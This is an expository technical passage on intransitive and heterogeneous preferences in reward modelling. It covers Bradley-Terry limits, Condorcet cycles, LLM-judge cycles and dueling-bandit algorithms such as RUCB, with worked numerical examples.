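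Their model treats a person as a mixture of consistent rankings, one of which applies at each moment. The mixture can have any proportions, but it still limits the choice probabilities:

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \le 1$$

Under the mixture model, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C at least 40% of the time. This is a lower limit on A's chances, whereas the stochastic triangle inequality described earlier sets an upper one. The mixture model allows some cycles but rules out some tables that contain none. For example, if both rates are 90%, A must beat C at least 80% of the time, so no mixture of rankings could produce a rate of 70%, even though that would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

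Most of the evidence for intransitivity disappears under this test. Regenwetter and colleagues applied it to 107 sets of choices pooled across people, including May's. Twelve fell outside the limits, four of them by a statistically significant amount, which is no more than chance would produce at the 5% level. Only one of Tversky's eight students significantly violated the limits. The researchers then repeated his experiment with 18 unscreened undergraduates, updating the prizes and adding two new sets of gambles. One person significantly violated the limits, in two of the three sets.

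These results don't establish that circular preferences are rare. With 20 choices per pair, an observed share near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a small violation is easy to miss. In simulations, the test caught about 77% of violations, but the researchers drew those violations at random from all the tables outside the limits, including some far outside. The pooled data are even weaker evidence, because if half the people in a study cycle in one direction and half in the other, every pooled share is 50% and the data fit the model perfectly.

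In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, however, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries in which each one is more likely than not to pay more than the next, and the last is more likely than not to pay more than the first. They found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference, even after they considered explanations based on noisy but transitive choice. Together, these experiments suggest that people can make cyclic choices when the options are designed to produce them, but they don't show how often this happens with ordinary options.

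The argument about consistency has little bearing on fitting a reward model. The student in the table passes Regenwetter and colleagues' test (p = 0.34), so a changing but always consistent ranking could explain the choices. Whether or not it does, the choice probabilities are the same, and Bradley-Terry scores fit them badly. A mixture of consistent rankings is a much weaker assumption than the single hidden score that Bradley-Terry requires.

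The failure would also affect a system's choices, because whichever gamble it offered this student, the student would prefer another at least 75% of the time. The student would lose little from the mistake, however, since the expected winnings range only from $1.46 to $1.83. Tversky produced circular preferences by using options of similar value that traded off two criteria, and in such cases a wrong choice makes little difference. Circular preferences among options of very different value would be more worrying, but none appeared in these experiments.

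### Majorities that go in circles

Groups can have circular preferences even if none of their members do. Suppose three annotators rank the same responses:

- Annotator 1 ranks them A, B, C.
- Annotator 2 ranks them B, C, A.
- Annotator 3 ranks them C, A, B.

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, which has the same structure as the professor's three days and the flats' three criteria.

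Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove exactly when scores can represent majority preferences. They require only that if a majority prefers one response to another, it has the higher score. This is much looser than the Bradley-Terry model, because the size of the majority doesn't have to match the size of the score gap. If there are no ties, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

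To check for cycles, it is enough to check every group of three options, because any cycle contains one of length three. Suppose A beats B and B beats C in a longer cycle. If C beats A, those three form a cycle. If A beats C, removing B leaves a shorter cycle, and repeating the argument eventually gives a cycle of three.

Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and a population is described by the share of people who hold each ranking. Liu and colleagues sampled possible combinations of shares by computer and found that about 6% of them produce such a cycle. This figure is a proportion of possible populations, not a measurement of real people, whose rankings usually have something in common.

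For larger numbers of responses, they prove that a cycle becomes almost certain. With $n$ responses and at least three annotators,

$$P(\text{cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. In the simplest version, each annotator independently draws a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. A more realistic version uses what they call the *Luce model*. Every response has a positive weight, and an annotator builds a ranking from the top down, drawing each response with probability proportional to its weight among those that remain. The weights have to stay within fixed bounds as the number of responses grows.

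From this, Liu and colleagues conclude that reward-based methods cannot fully align a model with human preferences. But their voters don't support such a strong conclusion. If an annotator ranks responses in the way just described, the chance that response $i$ comes above response $j$ is

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ are the two weights. This is exactly the Bradley-Terry model, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. The population as a whole therefore has no cycle, and a reward model with enough data from different annotators could represent it perfectly. The cycles appear because the theorem keeps the number of annotators fixed while the number of responses grows. They are accidents of a small panel.

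If A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, then in the population A beats B two-thirds of the time, B beats C two-thirds of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. Yet about 2.5% of randomly drawn panels of three annotators will have circular majorities. Adding responses creates more triples that could form a cycle by chance, so the probability of at least one cycle rises towards certainty. The theorem matters if the designer wants to follow the panel's own majority. If the panel is only a sample of users, its cycles are partly noise, and more annotators would reduce them.

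Cycles can also exist in a whole population. The three annotators' rankings would produce one if each ranking belonged to a third of all users. Liu and colleagues cite research that found cycles in real data, but they don't measure how often cycles occur among responses to real prompts.

Even a true cycle doesn't always affect which response is chosen. In another of their examples, three responses form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, and a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53%. The fourth has the highest average, so a Bradley-Terry model fit to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair would correctly choose it. A cycle affects the choice only if it includes the best responses, but then the effect can be large. In the three-annotator example, any single response loses to one of the others two-thirds of the time, while a policy that picks all three equally often never loses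 more than half the time on average.

### Differences that a pooled score hides

Disagreement between annotators can mislead a reward model even when their preferences contain no cycle. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Two people would agree at about that rate if everyone chose the more popular response in each pair 84% of the time, or if 84% of people always chose one response and the other 16% always chose the other. The Bradley-Terry model fits both cases equally well when there are only two responses, but the distinction matters when there are more.

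Liu and colleagues give a case with five annotators. Two rank the responses A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B:

| | against A | against B | against C | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| B | 0 | – | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 0.6 |

C beats each of the others 60% of the time, so it is the Condorcet winner. But A is the Borda winner, so a reward model fitted to an equal number of comparisons of each pair ranks A first. A policy trained to maximise that reward would produce A, although most annotators prefer C to A.

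*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that, in general, a single score fitted to the pooled comparisons follows the Borda order, as it does here. The result covers any *hidden context*, meaning something that affects people's judgements but is missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion they have in mind.

The reward model may not have made a mistake. If everybody gets A, two people get their favourite and three get their second choice. If everybody gets C, three get their favourite and two get the response they like least. Many people would think A is fairer. But the Borda winner depends on which other options are included, and without B, C wins by three votes to two. The designer may never have decided whether to prefer a compromise or a majority favourite.

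A pooled score can also lose information about how much people care. Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer one response and the other 40% consider it harmful. If everyone always picks the response they prefer, it wins 60% of its comparisons, however great the harm. Noise in people's choices can restore some of this information. If those who slightly prefer the response pick it only 55% of the time and those who consider it harmful pick it 5% of the time, it wins 35% of comparisons overall and loses. Whether the pooled score reflects the strength of people's feelings therefore depends on how their choices vary, which a link function has to assume.

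A designer might hope to find the different groups in the data and treat them separately. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem by Qin and colleagues that rules this out if annotators differ in hidden ways and the data contain only pairwise preferences. To recover the distribution of preferences, the learner needs rankings of at least three responses. It is easy to see why with two imaginary populations:

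- Half the people rank the responses A, B, C, and half rank them C, B, A.
- Half the people rank the responses B, C, A, and half rank them A, C, B.

In both populations, every pair splits 50–50. If each annotator judges only one pair, no amount of data can distinguish the populations. Yet a company that could offer two versions of a chatbot should base them on A and C in the first population, and on A and B in the second. Asking each annotator to rank all three responses would distinguish them. Collecting all three pairwise comparisons from the same person would also work, as long as the dataset records who made them and the person is consistent.

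*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more complicated reward model for a different purpose, to learn from the conflicting labels of crowds of annotators in simulated robot tasks. The model combines four networks, called experts, with another network that sets the weight of each expert for each trajectory. It was tested on six locomotion tasks, two mazes and five manipulation tasks, and had the best average performance in each group, though not on every task. One of the baselines is the same model with a single expert, so comparing the two isolates the effect of having several.

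But the weights depend on the trajectory, not on the annotator. The four experts' outputs add up to one reward for each trajectory, and the model puts these rewards into the usual Bradley-Terry formula. If two annotators disagree about the same pair, the model makes the same prediction for both. The experts make the reward function more flexible, which may well make it more robust to conflicting labels, but they don't recover the groups hidden in pairwise data and cannot represent cyclic preferences.

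Hidden differences between users are the failure most likely to change a deployed policy, because unlike a cycle, they don't require an unusual pattern of preferences. Two groups of users and one unpopular third response are enough to change the winner, and you couldn't detect this from the reward model's scores.

### Judging a sequence by its decisions

Comparisons of trajectories need a further assumption about what people are judging. The standard model adds up the rewards in each clip and compares the totals. But people may care more about whether the decisions were good. Under *regret-based preferences*, they judge a clip by how far its decisions fell short of the best ones available. In an environment without randomness, the shortfall is

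$$\mathrm{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[r(\tau) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the total reward in the clip and $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that a policy could still earn from state $s$.

Suppose a delivery van gets 10 points for reaching its destination and loses one point for every move. In one clip it starts ten moves away and drives three moves towards the destination. In another it starts two moves away and drives three moves in the wrong direction. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the standard model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. In the first clip the van makes no mistakes, so its regret is 0. In the second it could have scored 8 but can now score at most 2, so its regret is 6. Most people would surely say the van drove better in the first clip.

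Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested the two assumptions on people in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*. They taught people a delivery game of this kind and asked them to compare pairs of short clips. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate each clip's total reward and regret. Regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did. Reward functions learned under the regret assumption also produced policies better aligned with what people wanted.

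The evidence comes from a simple game in which people could see roughly what the best move was. On a task where they can't tell what an expert would do, they may be unable to judge regret and judge by visible results instead. Regret is also harder for the learner to compute, because $V^*$ depends on the whole environment as well as on the reward. Contrastive preference learning, a later method, avoids much of this difficulty by putting the policy directly into the preference model.

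The wrong assumption may not lead to the wrong policy. Suppose people judge by regret, but a designer fits a reward model that assumes they judge by total reward. If the fit is exact, the reward it learns for each step can be the negative of that step's regret, which is zero for a best action and below zero for anything worse. A policy that maximises this learned reward still takes the best action everywhere.

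A slightly different fit can produce a bad policy. If all the clips have the same length, adding 0.1 to the reward of every step changes no comparison, so the shift is consistent with the data. But the van then receives 0.1 for every correct move and nothing after it arrives. If driving back and forth adds more reward through extra steps than it loses through regret, the best policy under the fitted reward never makes the delivery. The same ambiguity exists under the standard model, but there the designer may know that moves should have negative reward. A learned regret has no such natural scale. It also describes the best actions in one environment, so it may be useless as a reward if a road closes.

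### Cycles in AI judges

Many developers now use language models instead of people to compare responses. A model can make far more comparisons than a team of annotators, but its judgements need not come from a single score either. Yuan and colleagues point out that a model's criteria may differ from what people intend and may vary between prompts and contexts. A judge that rewards brevity in one comparison and detail in another can produce a cycle, just as the buyer of flats can.

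Some cycles come from the order in which the judge reads the responses. Lee and colleagues note that preference models often favour the first of two responses read in a row. Suppose a judge compares three equally good responses in pairs and chooses the first of each pair 73% of the time. If the developer always shows A before B, B before C and C before A, then A will usually beat B, B will usually beat C and C will usually beat A, although the judge has no preference among the three.

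The developer can easily remove this kind of cycle by showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results, which gives 50% for each pair here. If the bias adds a fixed amount to the first response's lead, averaging also gives a consistent order when the responses are unequal. However, averaging changes the link function. A response that leads by one point would win 73% of the time under the logistic curve, but it wins 69% of the time after averaging if there is a one-point bias toward whichever response is shown first. The order of the responses is still right, but a Bradley-Terry fit understates the gap between them.

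*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) studied AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by how often a judge prefers their responses to those of a fixed baseline. It found that the judges' preferences were not transitive and that the ranking depended on the choice of baseline. Comparing all the chatbots with one another and then fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results gave more reliable rankings.

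Most of the cycles in the human data may arise because a person ranks the options differently on different days. That explanation is less convincing for a language model run without random sampling, which gives nearly the same answer whenever it gets the same question. A cycle in its answers therefore reflects how it treats different pairs, and asking again won't remove it.

The fix suggests that judges' cycles are often mild enough that a good summary is still possible. A leaderboard can average over many prompts and opponents. Training is more vulnerable to cycles, because the algorithm searches for whatever responses the judge prefers, including ones that win only against a particular opponent. If the judge's preferences are circular, a policy that learns to beat a fixed baseline may get worse against its own earlier versions, so a rising win rate against one opponent is not enough to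 show that the policy has improved.

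## Dueling bandits: finding the best option from wins and losses

If people's choices don't follow from hidden scores, a learner can still look for an option that beats the others. Dueling-bandit algorithms do this using only wins and losses. The first ones assumed almost as much about preferences as the Bradley-Terry model does, but later ones assume only that there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option more than half the time.

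### Two ways to charge for a duel

After each duel, the learner uses the result to choose the next pair from its $K$ options. The basic algorithms assume that each pair has a fixed win probability and that duels are independent, so they don't account for users whose tastes drift.

The average regret defined earlier charges each round the mean shortfall of the two options. *Weak regret* charges only for the better one:

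$$\min(\Delta_{i^*,a_t},\, \Delta_{i^*,b_t})$$

In the earlier example, where the best option beats A 70% of the time and B 60% of the time, a duel between A and B has an average regret of 0.15 and a weak regret of 0.10. A duel between the best option and A has an average regret of 0.10 and a weak regret of zero.

The appropriate measure depends on what the user receives. *The K-armed dueling bandits problem* considers a search engine that mixes the results of two ranking methods on one page. Average regret fits this case because a bad method spoils part of the page. Weak regret is a closer fit for a chatbot that shows two responses and lets the user keep one. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) uses clinical trials as an example where average regret is appropriate, because an inferior treatment can do serious harm.

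Weak regret is also easier to keep low. A learner that has found the best option can put it in every duel and keep testing the others in the second slot without adding weak regret. Each such test adds to average regret, so the learner eventually has to play the best option against itself. ("Strong regret" can mean either the sum of the two shortfalls or the larger one.) The results below are about average regret unless otherwise noted.

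### From a full order to a single winner

Interleaved Filter, the algorithm in *The K-armed dueling bandits problem*, keeps one current candidate and duels it against each remaining option in turn. After $n$ duels between the candidate and an opponent, the learner puts an interval of $\pm\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ around the observed win rate, with $\delta = 1/(TK^2)$. The match is settled if the whole interval lies on one side of 1/2. An opponent that loses drops out. If an opponent wins, it becomes the new candidate and the old one drops out. When this happens in the better of the paper's two versions, every option that was trailing the old candidate also drops out, even if its match wasn't settled.

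This last step saves many duels, but it relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which makes the best option's margin over the candidate at least as large as any other option's. So if some opponent has clearly beaten the candidate, the best option is almost certainly ahead of the candidate too and isn't dropped. The stochastic triangle inequality limits the regret from each match, because an opponent's shortfall can't exceed the candidate's shortfall plus the margin between the two. With both assumptions, expected regret grows as $K \log T / \Delta_{\min}$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the best option's smallest margin over any other option.

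Without strong transitivity, Interleaved Filter can become slow. If each option loses most often to the one ranked just above it, the candidate tends to be replaced by that option, so the algorithm moves up the ranking one place at a time and starts a new set of matches at each step. In *Beat the Mean Bandit*, Yue and Joachims (2011) simulated a case where better options beat worse ones 60% of the time, except that most beat the option just below them 63% of the time. This small violation made Interleaved Filter's regret grow faster than the number of options.

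Yue and Joachims also had evidence that real preferences violate strong transitivity. In experiments with six ranking methods on the ArXiv.org search engine, users preferred A to B 55% of the time, B to D 56% of the time, and A to D only 54% of the time. Relaxed transitivity with $\gamma = 1.5$ allows this. They say the table of preferences satisfies the triangle inequality, but the printed numbers don't, since A leads C by 5 percentage points and C leads E by 1, yet A leads E by 11. They note that their results also extend to a relaxed version of that inequality. Some of these irregularities may be noise because the margins are small.

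Their algorithm, Beat the Mean, compares every option with the same pool of opponents. In each round, the option with the fewest recorded duels plays a random opponent from those still in contention, and the learner records its win rate. When the lowest win rate is clearly below the highest, the learner drops the option with the lowest rate and deletes all duels against it. Under the paper's assumptions, the best option never has the lowest true average win rate while others remain, though it may not have the highest, as in the Condorcet and Borda example. Dropping only the worst option is therefore safe if the learner waits for enough evidence.

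The algorithm needs more evidence as $\gamma$ increases, and its regret bound contains a factor of $\gamma^7$, which is about 17 when $\gamma = 1.5$. Yue and Joachims expected $\gamma$ to be close to 1 in practice, but Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) found values of 4.85, 11.6 and 47.3 in sets of 16, 32 and 64 ranking methods. The smallest of these gives a factor of about 63,000. The designer also has to supply $\gamma$ in advance. If the guess is too low, the algorithm may choose the Borda winner, and if it is too high, the algorithm runs more duels than it needs.

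### RUCB, line by line

Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, dropped both the order and $\gamma$. Their algorithm, RUCB, assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, and it doesn't need to know in advance how many rounds it will run. It is optimistic, meaning that it gives each option the benefit of the doubt until the data rule it out. Each round has six steps:

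1. **Count the wins.** The number $w_{ij}$ records how often option $i$ has beaten option $j$, and $n_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji}$ is the number of duels between them.
2. **Make an optimistic estimate for each pair.** This is the observed win rate plus a bonus for uncertainty:
$$u_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{n_{ij}} + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{n_{ij}}}$$
The designer chooses $\alpha > 1/2$, and larger values mean more exploration. A pair that has never met gets a very high estimate, and an option's estimate against itself is exactly 1/2.
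3. **List the candidates.** An option is a candidate if its optimistic estimate is at least 1/2 against every opponent, so it could still be the Condorcet winner.
4. **Choose a champion.** If there is only one candidate, it becomes the champion and also the favourite. If there are several, the favourite is champion with probability 1/2, provided it is still a candidate, and the others share the remaining probability equally. If there is no favourite, all candidates have the same chance. If there are no candidates, the champion is a random option.
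5. **Choose a challenger.** This is the option $j$ with the highest $u_{jc}$ against the champion $c$. The champion itself is eligible, with its estimate of 1/2, but it loses ties.
6. **Run the duel and record the winner.**

Step 3 is optimistic about each option's chances of beating the others, which makes it easy to become champion. Step 5 is optimistic about the champion's opponents, so the champion plays itself only when every other option's optimistic estimate against it is below 1/2.

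Take the earlier example in which A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 95% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner and B is the Borda winner. Suppose that after 600 duels the observed win rates equal the true ones, no option has become the favourite, and $\alpha = 0.51$, the value Zoghi and colleagues used in their experiments. At the start of round 601 the estimates are:

| Pair | Duels | Wins for the first | Bonus | Estimate for the first | Estimate for the second |
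|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 300 | 165 | 0.104 | 0.654 | 0.554 |
| A and C | 280 | 154 | 0.108 | 0.658 | 0.558 |
| B and C | 20 | 19 | 0.404 | 1.354 | 0.454 |

An estimate above 1 can't be a probability, but this doesn't matter because the algorithm only compares estimates with one another and with 1/2.

**Round 601.** C is not a candidate, because its estimate against B is 0.454. A and B are both candidates, and a random draw makes A the champion. C is the challenger because its estimate against A is 0.558, slightly above B's 0.554. An option that can no longer be the overall winner can still be a useful test of the champion. Suppose A wins.

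In round 602, the candidates are the same, but the draw makes B the champion. A is the strongest challenger, at 0.654. Suppose A wins again, which lowers B's estimate against A to 0.553.

**Round 603.** The draw picks A. C's estimate against A has fallen to 0.556 but is still above B's, so C is the challenger again.

RUCB avoids choosing B, the Borda winner, because B needs an estimate of at least 1/2 against A to remain a candidate, however often it beats C.

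If the observed win rates stay at their true values, B stops being a candidate when its bonus against A falls below 0.05, which takes about $204 \ln t$ duels. Ruling out C as a challenger to A takes about the same number. Both conditions hold by around round 3,330, when A plays itself for the first time. The bonuses then rise slowly with $\ln t$, and an occasional further duel brings them down. After a million rounds, the learner has run about 5,700 duels between different options, with a total regret of about 140.

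### What the guarantee is worth

Zoghi and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, RUCB's regret satisfies

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) \le \hat C(\delta) + \sum_{j \ne i^*} \frac{2\alpha(\Delta_j + 4\Delta_{\max})}{\Delta_j^2} \ln T$$

at every time $T$. Here $\Delta_j$ is the winner's margin over option $j$, $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest of these margins, and $\hat C(\delta)$ doesn't depend on $T$. The part that grows with time therefore has one term per option, although the table contains $K(K-1)/2$ unknown probabilities. The favourite in step 4 makes this possible. The 2013 version of RUCB had no favourite, and its bound grew as $K^2 \log T$. Once the true winner is the favourite, it is champion at least half the time and quickly meets any option that still might beat it.

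The constant $\hat C(\delta)$ can be enormous because it contains a quantity raised to the power $1/(2\alpha - 1)$. In the three-option example with $\alpha = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the constant is about 4,500, and the whole bound is about 10,000 after a million rounds. This bound is loose but still informative, since a learner that never picks A could have a regret of 50,000. With $\alpha = 0.51$, the power is 50 and the constant exceeds $10^{197}$. The theorem still holds, but its bound on regret is too large to be useful for any real run, so the support for using this value in practice comes from experiments.

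Those experiments used 64 ranking methods from a standard search dataset, with simulated clicks. Over 4.5 million rounds, RUCB's average regret was less than half that of Condorcet SAVAGE, an earlier algorithm with the same assumption. RUCB's worst run was also better than SAVAGE's best. Beat the Mean's regret was still growing linearly when the experiment ended. The same data support the weaker assumption. At every subset size, more than 97% of subsets of the methods had a Condorcet winner, but the share with a complete order fell rapidly as the subsets grew, because some methods formed cycles. But the subsets overlap heavily, and one search dataset can't show how often other kinds of preferences have a Condorcet winner.

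How much better could an algorithm do? Komiyama, Honda and colleagues (2015), in *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, proved a limit for every algorithm that performs reasonably on all tables with a Condorcet winner. To rule out option $i$, the learner has to compare it with some option $j$ that beats it, which takes about $\ln T / d(q_{i,j}, 1/2)$ duels. Here $d$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a coin with bias $q_{i,j}$ and a fair one. If the learner uses the cheapest opponent for each option, regret still grows at least as fast as

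$$\sum_{i \ne i^*} \; \min_{j \text{ beats } i} \; \frac{\Delta_{i^*,i} + \Delta_{i^*,j}}{2\,d(q_{i,j}, 1/2)} \; \ln T$$

In the example, only A beats B, so ruling out B adds at least $5.0 \ln T$ of regret. The learner can rule out C by comparing it with A, which also adds $5.0 \ln T$, or with B, which adds only $0.10 \ln T$. Each duel between B and C adds twice as much regret as one between A and C, but B beats C so reliably that the learner needs only about a hundredth as many duels. The minimum total regret is thus $5.1 \ln T$, or about 70 after a million rounds. The rough figure for RUCB is 140, twice this minimum, because RUCB mostly tests C against A.

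Komiyama and colleagues also gave the first algorithm to reach the limit, RMED. One version of it searches for the opponent that rules out each inferior option with the least regret. In real data, that opponent is usually the Condorcet winner. This was always true for the six ArXiv methods, and in a set of 16 other ranking methods, using that opponent instead of the Condorcet winner changed regret by less than 1.2% on average.

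Their limit is the same if the learner knows that the options have a complete order. So assuming only a Condorcet winner, instead of a complete order, makes the problem no harder in the long run. This doesn't extend to stronger assumptions like Bradley-Terry, under which duels between some options also provide information about others.

### Proving a winner by elimination

If the aim is only to identify the winner, the learner can use bad options as opponents without penalty. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) shows how much this can reduce the number of comparisons needed.

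The direct way to prove that A is the Condorcet winner is to check that it beats everyone. With permitted error probability $\delta$, this takes a number of duels of the order of

$$H_{\text{cw}} = \log(1/\delta) \sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{1}{\Delta_{i^*,i}^2}$$

The other way is to show that every option except A loses to another option. If a Condorcet winner exists, it must then be A. This takes fewer comparisons when A beats the other options narrowly but they lose by wide margins to options other than A.

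The learner has to search because it doesn't know in advance which options beat which. Suppose $s_i$ of the $K$ options beat option $i$ by a margin of at least $m_i$. Finding one of them takes about $K/(s_i m_i^2)$ duels, since the learner has to try roughly $K/s_i$ opponents for about $1/m_i^2$ duels each. Confirming the defeat takes another $\log(1/\delta)/m_i^2$ duels. The total also includes $\log(1/\delta)$ times the largest search term, $K/(s_i m_i^2)$, across the options. Defeats by larger margins are quicker to confirm but may be harder to find, and the algorithm of Saad and colleagues balances the two well without knowing the table.

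For example, suppose one of 100 options beats each of the others 51% of the time, while each of the others loses to ten options 90% of the time. With $\delta = 0.05$, the direct formula gives about 3 million duels and the formula for elimination about 8,000. These figures show how the number of duels scales, not how many the algorithm would need, because the bound omits constants and several logarithmic factors, including a sixth power. In simulations with up to 900 options, the algorithm needed fewer duels than two earlier methods, and its advantage over one of them, Explore-Verify, grew with the number of options. All the tables were artificial and had many lopsided pairs among the losing options.

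Saad and colleagues also prove that the comparisons used in the search are unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors, because rearranging the table's entries can make the heavy defeats hard to find.

Under strong transitivity, elimination has no advantage, because every other option loses most heavily to the Condorcet winner. Algorithms designed for transitive preferences therefore miss the most informative duels when preferences aren't strongly transitive. But elimination depends more heavily on the assumption that a Condorcet winner exists. Checking directly whether A beats every other option will fail if A loses to one of them, whereas showing that every other option loses to something proves nothing about A unless a winner is known to exist.

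### When no option beats all the others

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. After enough duels, RUCB's optimistic estimate of each option's chance against the one that usually beats it falls below 1/2. RUCB then has no candidates, so it picks a random champion in each round and never settles on one option. If the designer stops it, it returns the option that beats the most others, but here all three are tied.

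An option that beats the most others is called a *Copeland winner*. At least one always exists, and if there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only Copeland winner. *Copeland regret* is based on the share of opponents that each option beats. If the best option beats 90% of its opponents and another beats 70%, choosing the second has a regret of 0.2. The measure ignores how strongly people prefer one option to another, since a win of 51% counts the same as a win of 99%. In the three-way cycle, all three options are Copeland winners, so regret is zero whatever the learner picks, even though every option has a rival that 70% of people prefer to it. The von Neumann winner avoids this problem by mixing the options.

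Double Thompson Sampling, which Wu and Liu introduced in 2016, is designed for Copeland winners. It keeps a probability distribution over each pair's win rate and draws a random value from it, rather than adding a bonus to the estimated rate. The draws vary widely for pairs that have rarely been compared and very little for pairs that have been compared often, so exploration concentrates on the most uncertain pairs. The "double" in the name refers to two rounds of draws. In the first, the algorithm draws a win rate for every pair and picks the option that beats the most others, after excluding options that would be behind even on optimistic estimates. In the second, it draws new win rates for the other options against this one and picks the strongest as the challenger.

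In the state reached at round 601, a draw for A against B usually falls between 0.50 and 0.60, and it favours B only about 4% of the time. Double Thompson Sampling would therefore choose B as its first option in roughly 6% of rounds, whereas RUCB does so half the time. The general guarantee for Double Thompson Sampling's Copeland regret grows as $K^2 \log T$, because the learner may need to work out which option wins in many pairs to count how many opponents each option beats.

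A learner can instead aim for the Borda winner, the option with the highest average win rate, and measure regret by how far each option's average win rate falls below that. Zoghi and colleagues point out that an ordinary bandit algorithm can do this. To measure an option, the learner plays it against a random opponent and treats a win as a payoff of 1. This works well for identifying the winner, but regret is higher than in an ordinary bandit because the random opponents add to it.

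Suppose A and B are evenly matched, A beats C 90% of the time, and B beats C 80% of the time. The average win rates are 0.70 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.15 for C. Because A and B are evenly matched, the learner can only find out that A has the higher average by running duels with C. But a duel between A and C has an average regret of 0.275, because C's average is so low. The regret would be about the same even if A and B were almost equally good.

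Worst-case regret therefore grows faster under Borda regret than under Condorcet regret. To tell apart two options that differ by $\Delta$, the learner needs about $1/\Delta^2$ duels. Under Condorcet regret, it can duel the two options against each other, so each duel adds about $\Delta$ and the total is about $1/\Delta$. If it never tells them apart, its regret is at most about $T\Delta$. The worst case is when these two amounts are equal, at $\Delta = 1/\sqrt{T}$, which gives regret of about $\sqrt{T}$. Under Borda regret, each informative duel may add a fixed amount, so the total is about $1/\Delta^2$. This equals $T\Delta$ when $\Delta = T^{-1/3}$, which gives regret of about $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, regret is roughly 1,000 at the first rate and 10,000 at the second, before constants. If the gap between the averages is fixed and clear, regret can still grow only as $\log T$.

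### How contexts bring the score back

The methods so far work with a short list of options that the learner can compare repeatedly. In a *contextual* dueling bandit, each round can bring a new prompt and new options, so the learner sees most pairs only once. Nearly all contextual algorithms handle this by assuming that each option has a hidden score.

In the *linear* version, a list of $d$ features $\phi(x,y)$ describes response $y$ to prompt $x$. The response's score is a weighted sum of these features, with weights $\theta$ that are the same for every prompt, and a link function $\mu$ gives the choice probability:

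$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \mu\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y_1) - \theta^\top \phi(x,y_2)\big)$$

Suppose the features are accuracy and brevity, with weights of 2 and 1. A response rated 0.9 for accuracy and 0.2 for brevity scores 2.0, and one rated 0.6 for both scores 1.8. Under the logistic link, people choose the first 55% of the time. The learner can predict this without having seen either response, because it has learned the weights from duels on other prompts.

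To choose a pair, a typical algorithm first picks the response with the highest estimated score. To pick the second, it adds a bonus to each response's score and takes the highest total. The bonus is large if the response differs from the first one in features whose weights are still uncertain. For example, if all past duels were between responses of similar length, the weight on brevity is still uncertain, so the algorithm favours a second response that is much shorter or longer than the first.

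*Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies duels whose results arrive late. Its regret bound grows roughly as $d\sqrt{T}/\kappa_\mu$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa_\mu$ is a lower limit on the slope of the link function. The leading term depends on the number of features instead of the number of options, which is the main benefit of assuming a score. The bound grows as $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $\log T$ because new prompts can always bring options that are nearly tied. The slope matters for the same reason as in Wang and colleagues' bound.

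*Neural* dueling bandits replace the weighted sum with a neural network. They no longer assume that the score is linear, but they still assume that one exists. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* defines both kinds of regret through a hidden utility $u$. Weak regret, for instance, becomes $u(y^*) - \max\{u(y_1), u(y_2)\}$. If preferences are circular, no such $u$ exists, so the algorithm's goal and its regret are both undefined. The learner could still fit a score, but the result would depend on which pairs it had chosen to compare, as the earlier analysis of Bradley-Terry fits showed.

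Some methods for a fixed list of options also reintroduce a score. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) turns duels into ordinary bandit problems. One of its methods, Sparring, runs two ordinary bandit algorithms. Each chooses an option, and the one whose option wins gets a payoff of 1. Komiyama and colleagues note that these methods assume a hidden utility for each option, which limits the tables the methods cover.

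More recent work combines ratings of single items with comparisons between pairs, since a website might have both. *Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (2025) studies a learner that receives both in every round, and shows that it can rule out each poor option using whichever kind of feedback does so more efficiently. This may be ratings for one option and duels for another. But the approach requires the same option to be best in both ratings and duels. If the option with the highest average rating loses most of its duels, combining the evidence doesn't help, and the designer has to decide which kind of feedback to trust.

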